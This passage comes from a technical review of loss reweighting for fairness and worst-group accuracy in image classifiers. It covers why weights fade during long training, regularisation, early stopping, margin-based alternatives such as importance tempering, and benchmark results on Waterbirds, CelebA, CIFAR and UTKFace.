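A separate validation set avoids this problem, but it can guide the choice of weights only if its images have group labels. Average accuracy is a poor guide because it usually favours ordinary training. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues list a higher average accuracy for ordinary training than for AFR (97.3% against 94.2%), but a much lower accuracy on the worst group (72.6% against 90.4%).

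Methods that need no group labels for training still use them for tuning. Qiu and colleagues tuned AFR this way and also measured its accuracy without tuning. With a fixed training length, $\gamma = 4$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 84.4%. On CelebA the same value gave 72.1%, while $\gamma = 2$ gave 81.1% and $\gamma = 8$ only 61.0%. All three CelebA results are well above the 47.2% from ordinary training, but a developer who guessed $\gamma = 8$ instead of $\gamma = 2$ would lose about 20 points.

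Tuning may not need many labels. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full improvement with only five group-labelled validation images. Retraining the last layer directly on those images led to overfitting and did worse than ordinary training, though on CelebA this method overtook AFR once more labels were available. Five images are too few to measure a group's accuracy, since even with ten images from a group, each mistake changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. AFR probably succeeded with so few because it works well on Waterbirds across a wide range of settings. More groups also require more labels.

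### Balanced weights and unbalanced predictions

Perfectly balanced weights do not ensure that the classifier treats groups equally. Asiaee and Aryan emphasise this limit of their method, which trains a series of simple classifiers on reweighted data. To promote equal opportunity, they give the positive examples in each group roughly the same total weight. They call this a surrogate for fairness because it constrains the training data, not the classifier's predictions.

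In the smile example, Kamiran and Calders' weights meet this condition exactly, with totals of 300 each for smiling women and smiling men. Suppose the trained network detects 90% of the women's smiles but only 75% of the men's, because beards hide some of their mouths. The weighted totals are still 300 each, so the rule leaves the weights unchanged. Weighting by counts can break a link between gender and smiling in the training data, but it can't make smiles equally easy to detect in both groups.

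A classifier can also perform well on every group without balanced weights. When Jo and colleagues set the weights using optimal transport, blond men in CelebA had about 11% of the total weight instead of a balanced 25%, yet worst-group accuracy was 90.4%. Retraining only the last layer with balanced weights had given 86%. Jo and colleagues trained the whole network, so the weights may not explain all of the difference, but the results show that giving each group equal total weight is not a reliable target.

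## When weights lose their effect

Even well-chosen weights may have little effect on the final network. When a network can't classify every training image correctly, the weights influence which mistakes it makes. But a large network can often classify them all correctly whatever the weights, and if training then continues long enough, the weighted network may end up almost the same as an unweighted one.

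### Why the weights fade

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, such as the last layer of a network. Write the label $y$ as +1 or −1, and let the classifier give image $x$ the score $\theta \cdot x$ and predict its sign. The weighted logistic loss is

$$\sum_i w_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i}\bigr)$$

This is the binary cross-entropy of one sigmoid, so the argument also applies to each label of a multi-label classifier.

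Suppose some $\theta$ classifies every training image correctly, so that the data are linearly separable. Doubling $\theta$ then leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers every loss. No finite $\theta$ is best, and training keeps making $\theta$ longer. Let $R$ be its length and $m_i$ the distance of image $i$ from the boundary. For large $R$, the loss is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-R m_i} = \sum_i e^{-R\left(m_i - \frac{\log w_i}{R}\right)}$$

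A weight of $w$ therefore has the same effect as moving an image closer to the boundary by $(\log w)/R$. For a weight of 10, this is 0.23 when $R = 10$ and 0.023 when $R = 100$. As $R$ grows, the images nearest the boundary also dominate the sum, and training approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest image. The weights do not affect its position. Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence for linear classifiers in 2017.

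In a numerical example, one cat is at $x = -1$ and one dog is at $x = +1$. The score is $ax + b$, with positive scores meaning "dog". The dog has a weight of 10 and the cat a weight of 1. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero and the training steps are very small, the dog's score $s$ after training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size) satisfies $s + e^s = 1 + 20t$. The cat's score, with its sign reversed, satisfies the same equation with $2t$ in place of $20t$.

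| Training time | Dog's score | Cat's score, sign reversed | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| 10 | 5.28 | 2.90 | −0.29 |
| 100 | 7.60 | 5.28 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 12.21 | 9.90 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.81 | 14.51 | −0.07 |

The cat reaches each score ten times later than the dog, so the weight changes only the speed. Both scores keep growing, but the difference between them settles at about 2.3, the logarithm of 10, with the dog's score higher. The boundary therefore drifts back towards 0, where it would have stayed with equal weights. This drift is so slow that the weight still has a visible effect at a training time of 1,000,000, which is ten million steps with a step size of 0.1.

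### Tests on deep networks

The proof covers linear classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They measured the share of images that each network labelled as dogs, using test images from all ten classes and images of random noise.

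Early in training, the weights strongly affected this share, but after 1,000 epochs Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the share. Networks with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. However, the 82% figure compares majority votes over nine starting points, which raises agreement by removing some of the random variation.

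The weights' effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, since the network could still memorise the labels. It faded too when BERT, a pretrained language network, was trained to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 to settle. Weights can therefore still affect a network trained for the usual time, even if their effect would eventually fade. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same early effect and later fading in a repetition on CIFAR-10.

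Byrd and Lipton also tried three common additions to training. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' effect. In the cat and dog example, this happens because a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$ stops the scores from growing. The boundary then settles at −0.30 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at −0.15 for $\lambda = 0.001$, so the effect of the same weight of 10 depends on $\lambda$. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because it leaves developers with no principled way to choose the penalty that gives a weight its intended effect.

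Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not restore the effect. A residual network (ResNet) with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but the response disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalisation. They could not fully explain this, because the network's final scores still grew large.

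### Weights that change during training

Changing the weights as training proceeds does not necessarily avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse any method that gives image $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$, which includes both fixed weights and Group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, each step is

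$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \bigl(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\bigr)\, x_i$$

Every step adds a linear combination of the training images to $\theta$. If the images are linearly independent, exactly one $\theta$ reachable from a given starting point fits all the labels perfectly. Any sequence of weights that drives the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same $\theta$ as ordinary training from that starting point.

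Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss. They assume that training continues indefinitely in small steps and that each image's weight settles at a value above zero. The outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks then become arbitrarily close as the width grows. For classification with logistic loss, they prove that linear models reach the same maximum-margin boundary with or without weights. They cannot extend this proof directly to wide networks, because the parameters grow without limit and the approximation used for squared loss breaks down.

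They also prove that a weak L2 penalty does not restore the effect of the loss weights. With squared loss, if the penalised network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the ordinary network by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty has to make the network fit its training images noticeably worse before the loss weights can matter.

These assumptions are strong. Practical networks have finite width and train for a finite time, so they may never approach the limit the theorem describes. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that remove images, because those images have zero weight.

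The error-targeted loss of Zhong and colleagues can lose its effect more directly. When the network classifies all its training images correctly, no images are left to reweight and only the ordinary loss remains, even if the network still confuses the same classes in new images.

### Stronger regularisation and early stopping

The clearest evidence that reweighting needs regularisation comes from the Group DRO experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. With the usual L2 coefficient of 0.0001, both ordinary training and Group DRO fitted almost every training image, even in the worst group. They then either raised the coefficient to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or stopped training after a few epochs. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

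| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual L2 penalty, full training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

In Sagawa and colleagues' results, Group DRO under the usual settings brought no improvement on CelebA but a gain of almost 17 points on Waterbirds, although they write that it brought no improvement under these settings. The networks used batch normalisation, which was not enough to preserve the effect of the weights on CelebA.

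Regularisation without weights lowered the worst group's accuracy further. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty forces the network to make mistakes, and ordinary training concentrates them in small groups because those groups contribute little to the average loss. With the same penalty, Group DRO's average test accuracy was 2.3 points lower than ordinary training's on CelebA but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds.

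Fixed weights also worked once Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time. When they sampled all groups at equal rates, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so this remedy also depends on group labels.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy drops more from training to test images for small groups than for large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group, before choosing the worst group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

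In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits by step 183. With weights, it separated all four by about step 70.

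A simplified model that treats each image's internal features as free parameters reproduces this order. If the common classes have $R$ times as many images as the rare ones, ordinary training takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to separate the rare classes as the common ones. With 100 times as many images, the rare classes take about ten times as long. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its size makes the model learn all the distinctions at about the same rate. The final result is the same with or without weights, so the benefit is largest if training stops before the unweighted model has caught up.

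Early stopping does not always help, however. Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons on more realistic data in which reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) applies group weights outside image classification, to structured prediction, where each output has several connected parts. It recommends tuning the group weights together with weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters at each step much as an L2 penalty does. It also recommends waiting until at least the second epoch before reweighting, since early losses can be high simply because the network has learned little.

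### Larger networks can do worse on small groups

A network can also make mistakes on its training images because it is too small to fit them all. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained with inverse-frequency group weights. On CelebA they widened a ResNet-10. On Waterbirds they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features.

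| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst group. They classified every training image of blond men and waterbirds on land correctly but failed on new ones.

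The likely reason is that these models tend to learn solutions that require memorising few images. If a training set has 90 waterbirds on water and 10 on land, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 10 exceptions. A model that relies on the bird has to memorise 25 images if recognising the bird fails on a quarter of them. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation, and weights do not change the number of exceptions.

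Simulations support this account. With 90% of 3,000 artificial examples in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the misleading feature, large models did better than small ones.

### Changing the margin instead of the weight

A constant outside the exponential fades as the scores grow, but a constant that multiplies the score does not. *Importance tempering*, from Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, uses this difference. For a network with score $q(x)$, it minimises

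$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{-y_i\, q(x_i)\, f_{g_i}}$$

where $f_g$ is a constant for group $g$. For networks whose output scales with a power of their parameters, Lu and colleagues prove that training approaches a solution (strictly, one that meets the usual conditions for a minimum) of

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, q(x_i) \ge \frac{1}{f_{g_i}}$$

A group with a smaller $f_g$ gets a larger margin. In the cat and dog example, setting $f$ to 0.5 for dogs and 1 for cats moves the boundary to −0.33, and it stays there however long training continues.

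The vector-scaling loss, which Kini and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies each class score by one constant and adds another. Zhai and colleagues explain that only the multiplier affects the final boundary. The added constant changes the course of training but not its limit, because adding a constant to the exponent is the same as multiplying the exponential by a weight.

Another solution is to change how quickly the loss falls. If it falls like one over the score instead of exponentially, a weight of 10 permanently moves the boundary in the example to −0.37. Zhai and colleagues list such losses as a promising way to keep using weights.

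Tempering helped more than weighting on imbalanced classes. Lu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half the classes cut to a hundredth of the size of the others. Accuracy on the worst class was 21.5% with ordinary training, 33.2% with weights and 57.2% with tempering. On CelebA, tempering reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 88.3% for Group DRO. But the Group DRO figure matches the early-stopping result of Sagawa and colleagues, although the table lists it only as having no strong L2 penalty. The comparison therefore does not show how the two methods differ after full training.

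Lu and colleagues also say they have refuted the idea that larger networks rely more on misleading features. With tempering, the best ResNet-10 on CelebA was the widest, at 86.7% worst-group accuracy, while with weights the best was much narrower, at 85.0%. However, they took each network's result from the epoch where it did best on validation images. The experiment therefore shows that a larger network can help when tempering is used, but not that the network would stay fair if it trained to the end.

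Margins that keep their effect also keep their cost. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, study a linear model that fits each image's score to $y/\Delta_g$, so a smaller $\Delta_g$ gives group $g$ a larger margin. If the true and misleading features are equally strong, each group's error is roughly

$$e^{-c\, \alpha_g n_g}, \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{n_g/\Delta_g^2}{\sum_h n_h/\Delta_h^2}$$

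where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $c$ does not depend on the group, apart from constant factors in the bounds.

Suppose the majority group has 190 images and the minority group has 10. With $\Delta = 1$ for both, $\alpha_g n_g$ is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Setting $\Delta_g$ to each group's share of the images makes $\alpha_g n_g$ 9.5 for both, which lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's. In simulations with these group sizes, lowering the minority's $\Delta$ further gave the majority the higher error. A developer who uses the strongest possible correction may therefore only change which group has the higher error.

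### Removing images or retraining the last layer

Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Unlike a weight, this changes which images the network has to fit. In the waterbirds example, if 10 images are kept on each background, a network that relies on the background has 10 exceptions to fit, while one that relies on the bird has only 5, so the bird becomes the easier feature to rely on. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing images of one class had a lasting effect on predictions that weights did not cancel.

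Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, less than 5% of each training set. Even so, in their 2020 experiments Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on such a small subset did about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all the data with a weighted loss. Balancing only the classes requires no group labels, and Idrissi and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can approach the results of more complicated methods.

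Another remedy uses all the data to learn features and balances only the images used to retrain the last layer. According to Qiu and colleagues, the original version, by Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains on held-out images with equal numbers from each group and gets results similar to Group DRO. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it may be unable to fit every held-out image, in which case weights can still have an effect. Qiu and colleagues' own method, AFR, also adds an L2 penalty that keeps the last layer's parameters close to their original values.

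In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why such retraining works by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the initial training and the retraining. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when its images were better balanced across groups than those used in the initial training. The benefit therefore comes mainly from better group balance rather than from retraining itself.

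Retraining the last layer was in one respect more reliable than training the whole network with class weights. On CelebA, a network trained with class weights had very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy close to the best that Hill and colleagues obtained by balancing classes in ordinary training.

They also checked whether the last layer reaches the maximum-margin boundary in practice. It still had not after ten times the usual number of steps, which is consistent with the slow drift in the cat and dog example. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a transformer, for text, so their results do not show how quickly the weights lose their effect in a pretrained vision transformer. The theory gives no fixed number of epochs either, because the time depends on how soon fine-tuning fits all the training images and how long it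 continues afterwards.

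## Single-label tasks: results and accuracy cost

Zhong and colleagues tried the error-targeted loss on four networks in single-label tasks, and it clearly reduced the confusion disparity on only one. Some of their other repairs did better, but the strongest ones caused new mistakes elsewhere. Methods that reweight demographic groups have worked better on photographs of faces, although their reported accuracy depends heavily on how each study calculates it.

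### Four networks on CIFAR

ResNet-18, VGG-11 and MobileNetV2 classify CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 classifies CIFAR-100. All four are convolutional designs published between 2015 and 2018. Zhong and colleagues started from one trained copy of each network and fine-tuned it five times per method with different random seeds. The five runs measure how much the fine-tuning varies, but the experiment did not test whether a separately trained original network would respond in the same way.

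They compared each method with ordinary fine-tuning using a rank-sum test, which measures whether one set of runs tends to rank above the other. With five runs per method, a p-value of 0.009, the lowest in their tables, means that every run of one method beat every run of the other. Output scaling always gives the same result, so its p-values of 0.009 come from counting a single result five times.

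The table gives the average confusion disparity for each method. For CIFAR-10, this is the difference between dog–cat and dog–bird confusion. For CIFAR-100, it is the difference between woman–girl and woman–boy confusion. Some methods appear at a mild and a strong setting, and a dash means the tuning rule did not select that setting.

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 |
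|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0740 | 0.0675 | 0.0415 | 0.0700 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0806 | 0.0603 | 0.0468 | 0.0680 |
| Error-targeted loss | 0.0654 | 0.0602 | 0.0916 | 0.0780 |
| Oversampling | 0.0651 | 0.0497 | 0.0418 | 0.0710 |
| Centroid distance | 0.0925 | 0.0634 | 0.0615 | 0.0590 |
| Weighted batch normalisation, mild | 0.0619 | 0.0530 | – | 0.0700 |
| Weighted batch normalisation, strong | 0.0553 | – | 0.0272 | 0.0450 |
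| Output scaling, mild | 0.0630 | 0.0560 | – | – |
| Output scaling, strong | 0.0425 | 0.0410 | 0.0240 | 0.0450 |

On ResNet-18, the error-targeted loss reduced the disparity from 0.0806 to 0.0654 and accuracy from 87.76% to 87.34%. Both differences are statistically significant. Because ordinary fine-tuning had increased the disparity, the reduction is 19% relative to the fine-tuned copy but only 12% relative to the original network. On VGG-11 the loss made no difference, and on CIFAR-100 the disparity rose. On MobileNetV2, the tuning rule picked an extreme setting, and the disparity almost doubled.

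Weighted batch normalisation did better on ResNet-18. At its mild setting, it reduced the disparity to 0.0619 with an accuracy of 87.74%, practically the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. On VGG-11, oversampling did best among the methods that did not significantly reduce accuracy.

In both the MobileNetV2 and CIFAR-100 experiments, every method that significantly reduced the disparity also reduced accuracy. Of these methods, output scaling lowered accuracy the least on CIFAR-100, to 69.4%, about one percentage point below the fine-tuned copy. On MobileNetV2, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.0% accuracy, strong output scaling reached 89.4%, and weighted batch normalisation reached 89.8% in its tuning run.

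Zhong and colleagues conclude that at least one method significantly reduced the disparity in every setting. The result is weaker by their own definition of a repair, which must cut the original error by 25% and lose no more than 1% of the original accuracy. On these averages, only oversampling on VGG-11 and output scaling on CIFAR-100 qualify, and no method does on ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2. The CIFAR-100 improvement is also small in absolute terms, since with 100 test images per class, a fall from 0.070 to 0.045 corresponds to five fewer mistakes.

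The single-pair version of the error-targeted loss did even worse. On all four networks, it produced more confusion between the chosen pair and lower average accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. On VGG-11, for example, the confusion between cats and dogs was 0.0866 instead of 0.0757. When Zhong and colleagues targeted two pairs at once on ResNet-18 (cat–dog and automobile–truck), the average confusion was 0.0670, compared with 0.0680 after ordinary fine-tuning.

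One of the better results for class pairs probably contains a copying error. For mild output scaling on MobileNetV2, the main table lists a cat–dog confusion of 0.0415 with no loss of accuracy. The appendix lists 0.053 for the same setting, and the method has no randomness that could explain the difference. The value 0.0415 is also the original network's disparity in the other experiment. If the appendix is right, the reduction from the original confusion of 0.0565 is 6%, not 27%.

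### Where the removed errors went

The published averages can be converted into counts of the mistakes between cats and dogs that each repair removed and the other mistakes it added. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so a confusion of 0.081 corresponds to 162 mistakes between cats and dogs, and an accuracy of 91.97% corresponds to 803 mistakes in total. The same calculation gives the following counts for each repair of VGG-11.

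| Method | Mistakes between cats and dogs | All other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 162 | 641 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 151 | 669 |
| Oversampling | 145 | 668 |
| Error-targeted loss | 173 | 698 |
| Weighted batch normalisation | 108 | 822 |
| Output scaling | 105 | 836 |
| Centroid distance | 182 | 2,416 |

Output scaling removed 57 mistakes between cats and dogs but added 195 other mistakes, more than three for each one removed. Weighted batch normalisation had almost the same ratio of added to removed mistakes when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Oversampling removed six mistakes between cats and dogs without adding any others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

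Zhong and colleagues' confusion matrices for VGG-11 show that output scaling and weighted batch normalisation both reduced the number of cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats. Weighted batch normalisation spread the new errors fairly evenly over the other classes, which may suit a developer who doesn't want them concentrated in one class.

The error-targeted loss corrected the labels of some cats that the network had labelled as dogs, but not those of the dogs it had labelled as cats. With the centroid method, the network no longer labelled any dogs as cats, but it labelled more cats as dogs and assigned many images from other classes to dog or frog. The method's average accuracy on this network was 74.0%, so it hardly counts as a repair. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reducing one confusion always increases another.

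### Errors that flip back and forth

Adding weight to mistakes produced more of them, apparently because training was very unstable. Zhong and colleagues observed this instability on both CIFAR datasets. In one epoch the network mislabelled dogs as cats much more often, and in another it did the reverse. They attribute this example to CIFAR-100, which has neither class, so they probably mean CIFAR-10.

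The way the loss works could explain the flipping. If the network currently labels most ambiguous animals as cats, the images that get extra weight are nearly all dogs. Training then moves the boundary so that more of these animals are labelled as dogs. If it moves too far, the misclassified images are nearly all cats, and the extra weight pushes the boundary back. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the spread of their results fits it in two of the four settings. For the pair in CIFAR-100, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.25 after ordinary fine-tuning. On MobileNetV2, the disparity of 0.0916 had a standard deviation of 0.048. But on ResNet-18, accuracy was as stable as with ordinary fine-tuning.

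### Age groups and hair colour

In experiments on faces, the groups are demographic, and the weights usually apply to whole groups rather than individual mistakes. Jung and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 to sort UTKFace photographs into three age groups and compared results across four ethnic groups. They trained another to recognise blond hair in CelebA and compared results for men and women. The table gives accuracy in percent and the difference of conditional accuracy, labelled "gap", in percentage points, both averaged over four runs.

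| Method | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.83 | 19.42 | 85.80 | 14.24 |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights | 79.27 | 17.92 | 77.60 | 15.49 |
| Label Bias Correction | 75.58 | 16.92 | 88.96 | 6.67 |
| FairBatch | 78.04 | 15.92 | 83.85 | 10.62 |
| Constrained optimisation (Cotter and colleagues) | 78.71 | 16.42 | 83.23 | 1.46 |
| Distillation with a penalty (MFD) | 81.83 | 16.08 | 90.97 | 4.44 |
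| FairDRO | 79.48 | 14.25 | 87.95 | 2.57 |

On UTKFace, FairBatch narrowed the gap by 3.5 points and FairDRO by 5.2. FairBatch's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 2.5 points) that four runs are too few to clearly separate the two methods. Jung and colleagues describe the simpler reweighting methods as ineffective on this dataset, which is too harsh a description of FairBatch.

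How the methods compare also depends on the measure. For UTKFace, the appendix reports a stricter measure based on equalized odds that also compares which wrong age groups the network predicts. It was 13.78 with no penalty, 11.06 with FairDRO and 11.22 with Kamiran and Calders' weights, the simplest rule. The 11.22 needs some caution because its reported standard deviation is 0.00, which is odd for four training runs.

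FairDRO did not lower accuracy on either dataset, and on UTKFace it raised accuracy for the worst combination of age and ethnicity from 61.00% to 65.75%. Jung and colleagues say that it again had a smaller gap than its rivals on CelebA, but in their table this does not hold for constrained optimisation, which has a gap of 1.46 and lower accuracy. MFD was the most accurate method on both datasets, but it requires training a "teacher" network first and then a second network to imitate it, with a penalty for differences between groups.

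These accuracies weight every combination of class and group equally. Blond men make up between 1% and 2% of the CelebA images in this experiment but count for a quarter of the score. A method can therefore raise this accuracy by fixing a few errors on blond men, even if it adds a larger number on dark-haired women. The networks with no penalty were also trained on a loss balanced in this way, so the comparison shows what each method adds to simple group weights, not to ordinary training.

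### Gap penalties on faces and skin lesions

Hänel and colleagues also found that the gap between groups can be reduced without lowering accuracy. They predicted smiles in CelebA and three age groups in UTKFace, and classified more than 33,000 photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. On CelebA, accuracy stayed at about 90% with every penalty. On UTKFace, all five penalties raised accuracy when the groups were men and women, and four of the five raised it when the groups were defined by ethnicity.

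The penalties may explain little of the higher accuracy. Hänel and colleagues trained a baseline network and then continued training it with a penalty. They do not report results for a copy trained equally long without the penalty, the comparison that ordinary fine-tuning provides in the CIFAR experiments. They also chose the penalty strengths by hand and took the figures in their main tables from validation images.

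Penalising a disparity measure did not always reduce that measure the most. With gender on UTKFace, the baseline had a squared equalized-odds gap of 0.166. Penalising that gap directly reduced it to 0.081, while the intersection-over-union penalty reduced it to 0.030. With ethnicity, the gap was 0.250 with the squared equalized-odds penalty and between 0.098 and 0.148 with the other four penalties. Noisy estimates from small batches are a plausible cause.

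The CelebA results raise a different doubt, because some of the improvement may come from probabilities moving towards 0.5, an effect that Hänel and colleagues themselves warn about. With younger and older people as the groups, the squared equalized-odds penalty brought the measures for both equalized odds and demographic parity close to zero, at an accuracy of 90.2%. Unless smiling is equally common in both groups, a network can meet both criteria only if its outputs hardly depend on whether the person smiles. The accuracy shows that the network's decisions did depend on smiling, but Hänel and colleagues calculate the measures from its probabilities. A network that gave every smiling face a probability of 0.55 and every other face 0.45 would score almost perfectly on both measures, because the two probabilities are so close.

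They also systematically varied the penalty strength $\lambda$ for the intersection-over-union penalty and evaluated the results on test images. The steady trade-off between accuracy and the gap appeared only with ethnicity on UTKFace. With gender, where the baseline gap was small, a stronger penalty worsened both accuracy and the gap, though some settings improved both. On the skin lesions, where the baseline gap between men and women was also small, the results showed no relation to $\lambda$. The penalties for equalized odds raised the AUC in the main experiment on these images. This is weak evidence that they help, because few lesions are malignant and the effect of $\lambda$ looked random.

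### A test with a known cause

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly which features produce a gap. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* by using synthetic brain scans. They deformed a template brain to create 2,002 imaginary patients. About half had a "disease", a change in one region of the brain. A harmless change in another region was present in 70% of the diseased patients but only 30% of the healthy ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

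They also trained the same network on a copy of the dataset without the harmless change, and it had only small gaps between the two groups. With the harmless change near the diseased region, the gap in true positive rates grew by 22 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates by 20. With the change on the other side of the brain, the increases were 17 and 12 points.

Reweighing, the count-based rule that Kamiran and Calders use, almost completely removed these additional gaps. It gives diseased patients with the harmless change a weight of about 0.71 and those without it a weight of 1.67. The table shows the results, in percent and averaged over five runs, for the change near the diseased region.

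| Measure | No weights | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, patients with the harmless change | 93.9 | 84.3 |
| True positive rate, patients without it | 73.5 | 84.7 |
| False positive rate, patients with the harmless change | 26.8 | 14.4 |
| False positive rate, patients without it | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 87.7 | 84.3 |

After reweighing, the network detected fewer cases among patients with the harmless change but also raised far fewer false alarms about them. Among patients without the change, it detected more cases and raised more false alarms. Reweighing thus moved the two groups' rates towards each other, whereas the gap penalty lowered both groups' true positive rates on CelebA.

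Reweighing lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, or by 1.9 points when the change was on the other side of the brain. This loss is less serious than it looks because the unweighted network's extra accuracy came from the shortcut. The network that never saw a harmless change had an accuracy of 84.8%. The shortcut helped because the test patients had the same 70:30 pattern as the training patients. If half the patients in each class had the harmless change, the misleading pattern would be absent, and the rates in the table would give an accuracy of 83.2% without weights and 84.6% with them.

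Two other remedies were less successful. Training the network to discard information about a patient's group left gaps of 12 and 16 points when the change was near the diseased region, although the network could no longer predict the group better than chance. Training a separate network for each group introduced new gaps, because one group's training images were mostly diseased and the other's mostly healthy.

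Conditions were unusually favourable for reweighing. There was only one source of bias, every group label was correct, and training stopped when the validation loss stopped improving, which left less time for the effect of the weights to fade. Stanley and colleagues point out that reweighing has failed on several real medical datasets, and suggest that additional, unlabelled sources of bias may explain this.

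### A benchmark of twelve methods

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues compared weighted losses with other methods in *VB-Mitigator*, a library presented at a 2025 workshop and published in January 2026. They ran twelve methods five times each on CelebA, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the type of car is correlated with both the background, urban or rural, and a second object in the picture. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of the four methods that reweight and of four others.

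| Method | What it does | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Weights groups by their loss | 48.9 | 66.4 | 20.0 |
| Learning from Failure | Weights images that a biased second network gets wrong | 58.6 | 94.4 | 46.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Weights a first network's mistakes | 74.7 | 90.9 | 72.5 |
| DebiAN | Weights groups found by a second network | 49.2 | 94.7 | 49.0 |
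| Domain Independent | Trains a separate output layer for each group | 84.9 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
| Bias Balance | Adjusts the scores for how often class and group coincide | 85.7 | 93.2 | 66.2 |
| BAdd | Supplies the biased features during training so that the network need not learn them | 89.0 | 94.0 | 84.6 |
| MAVias | Finds likely biases with large pretrained models and penalises their use | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |

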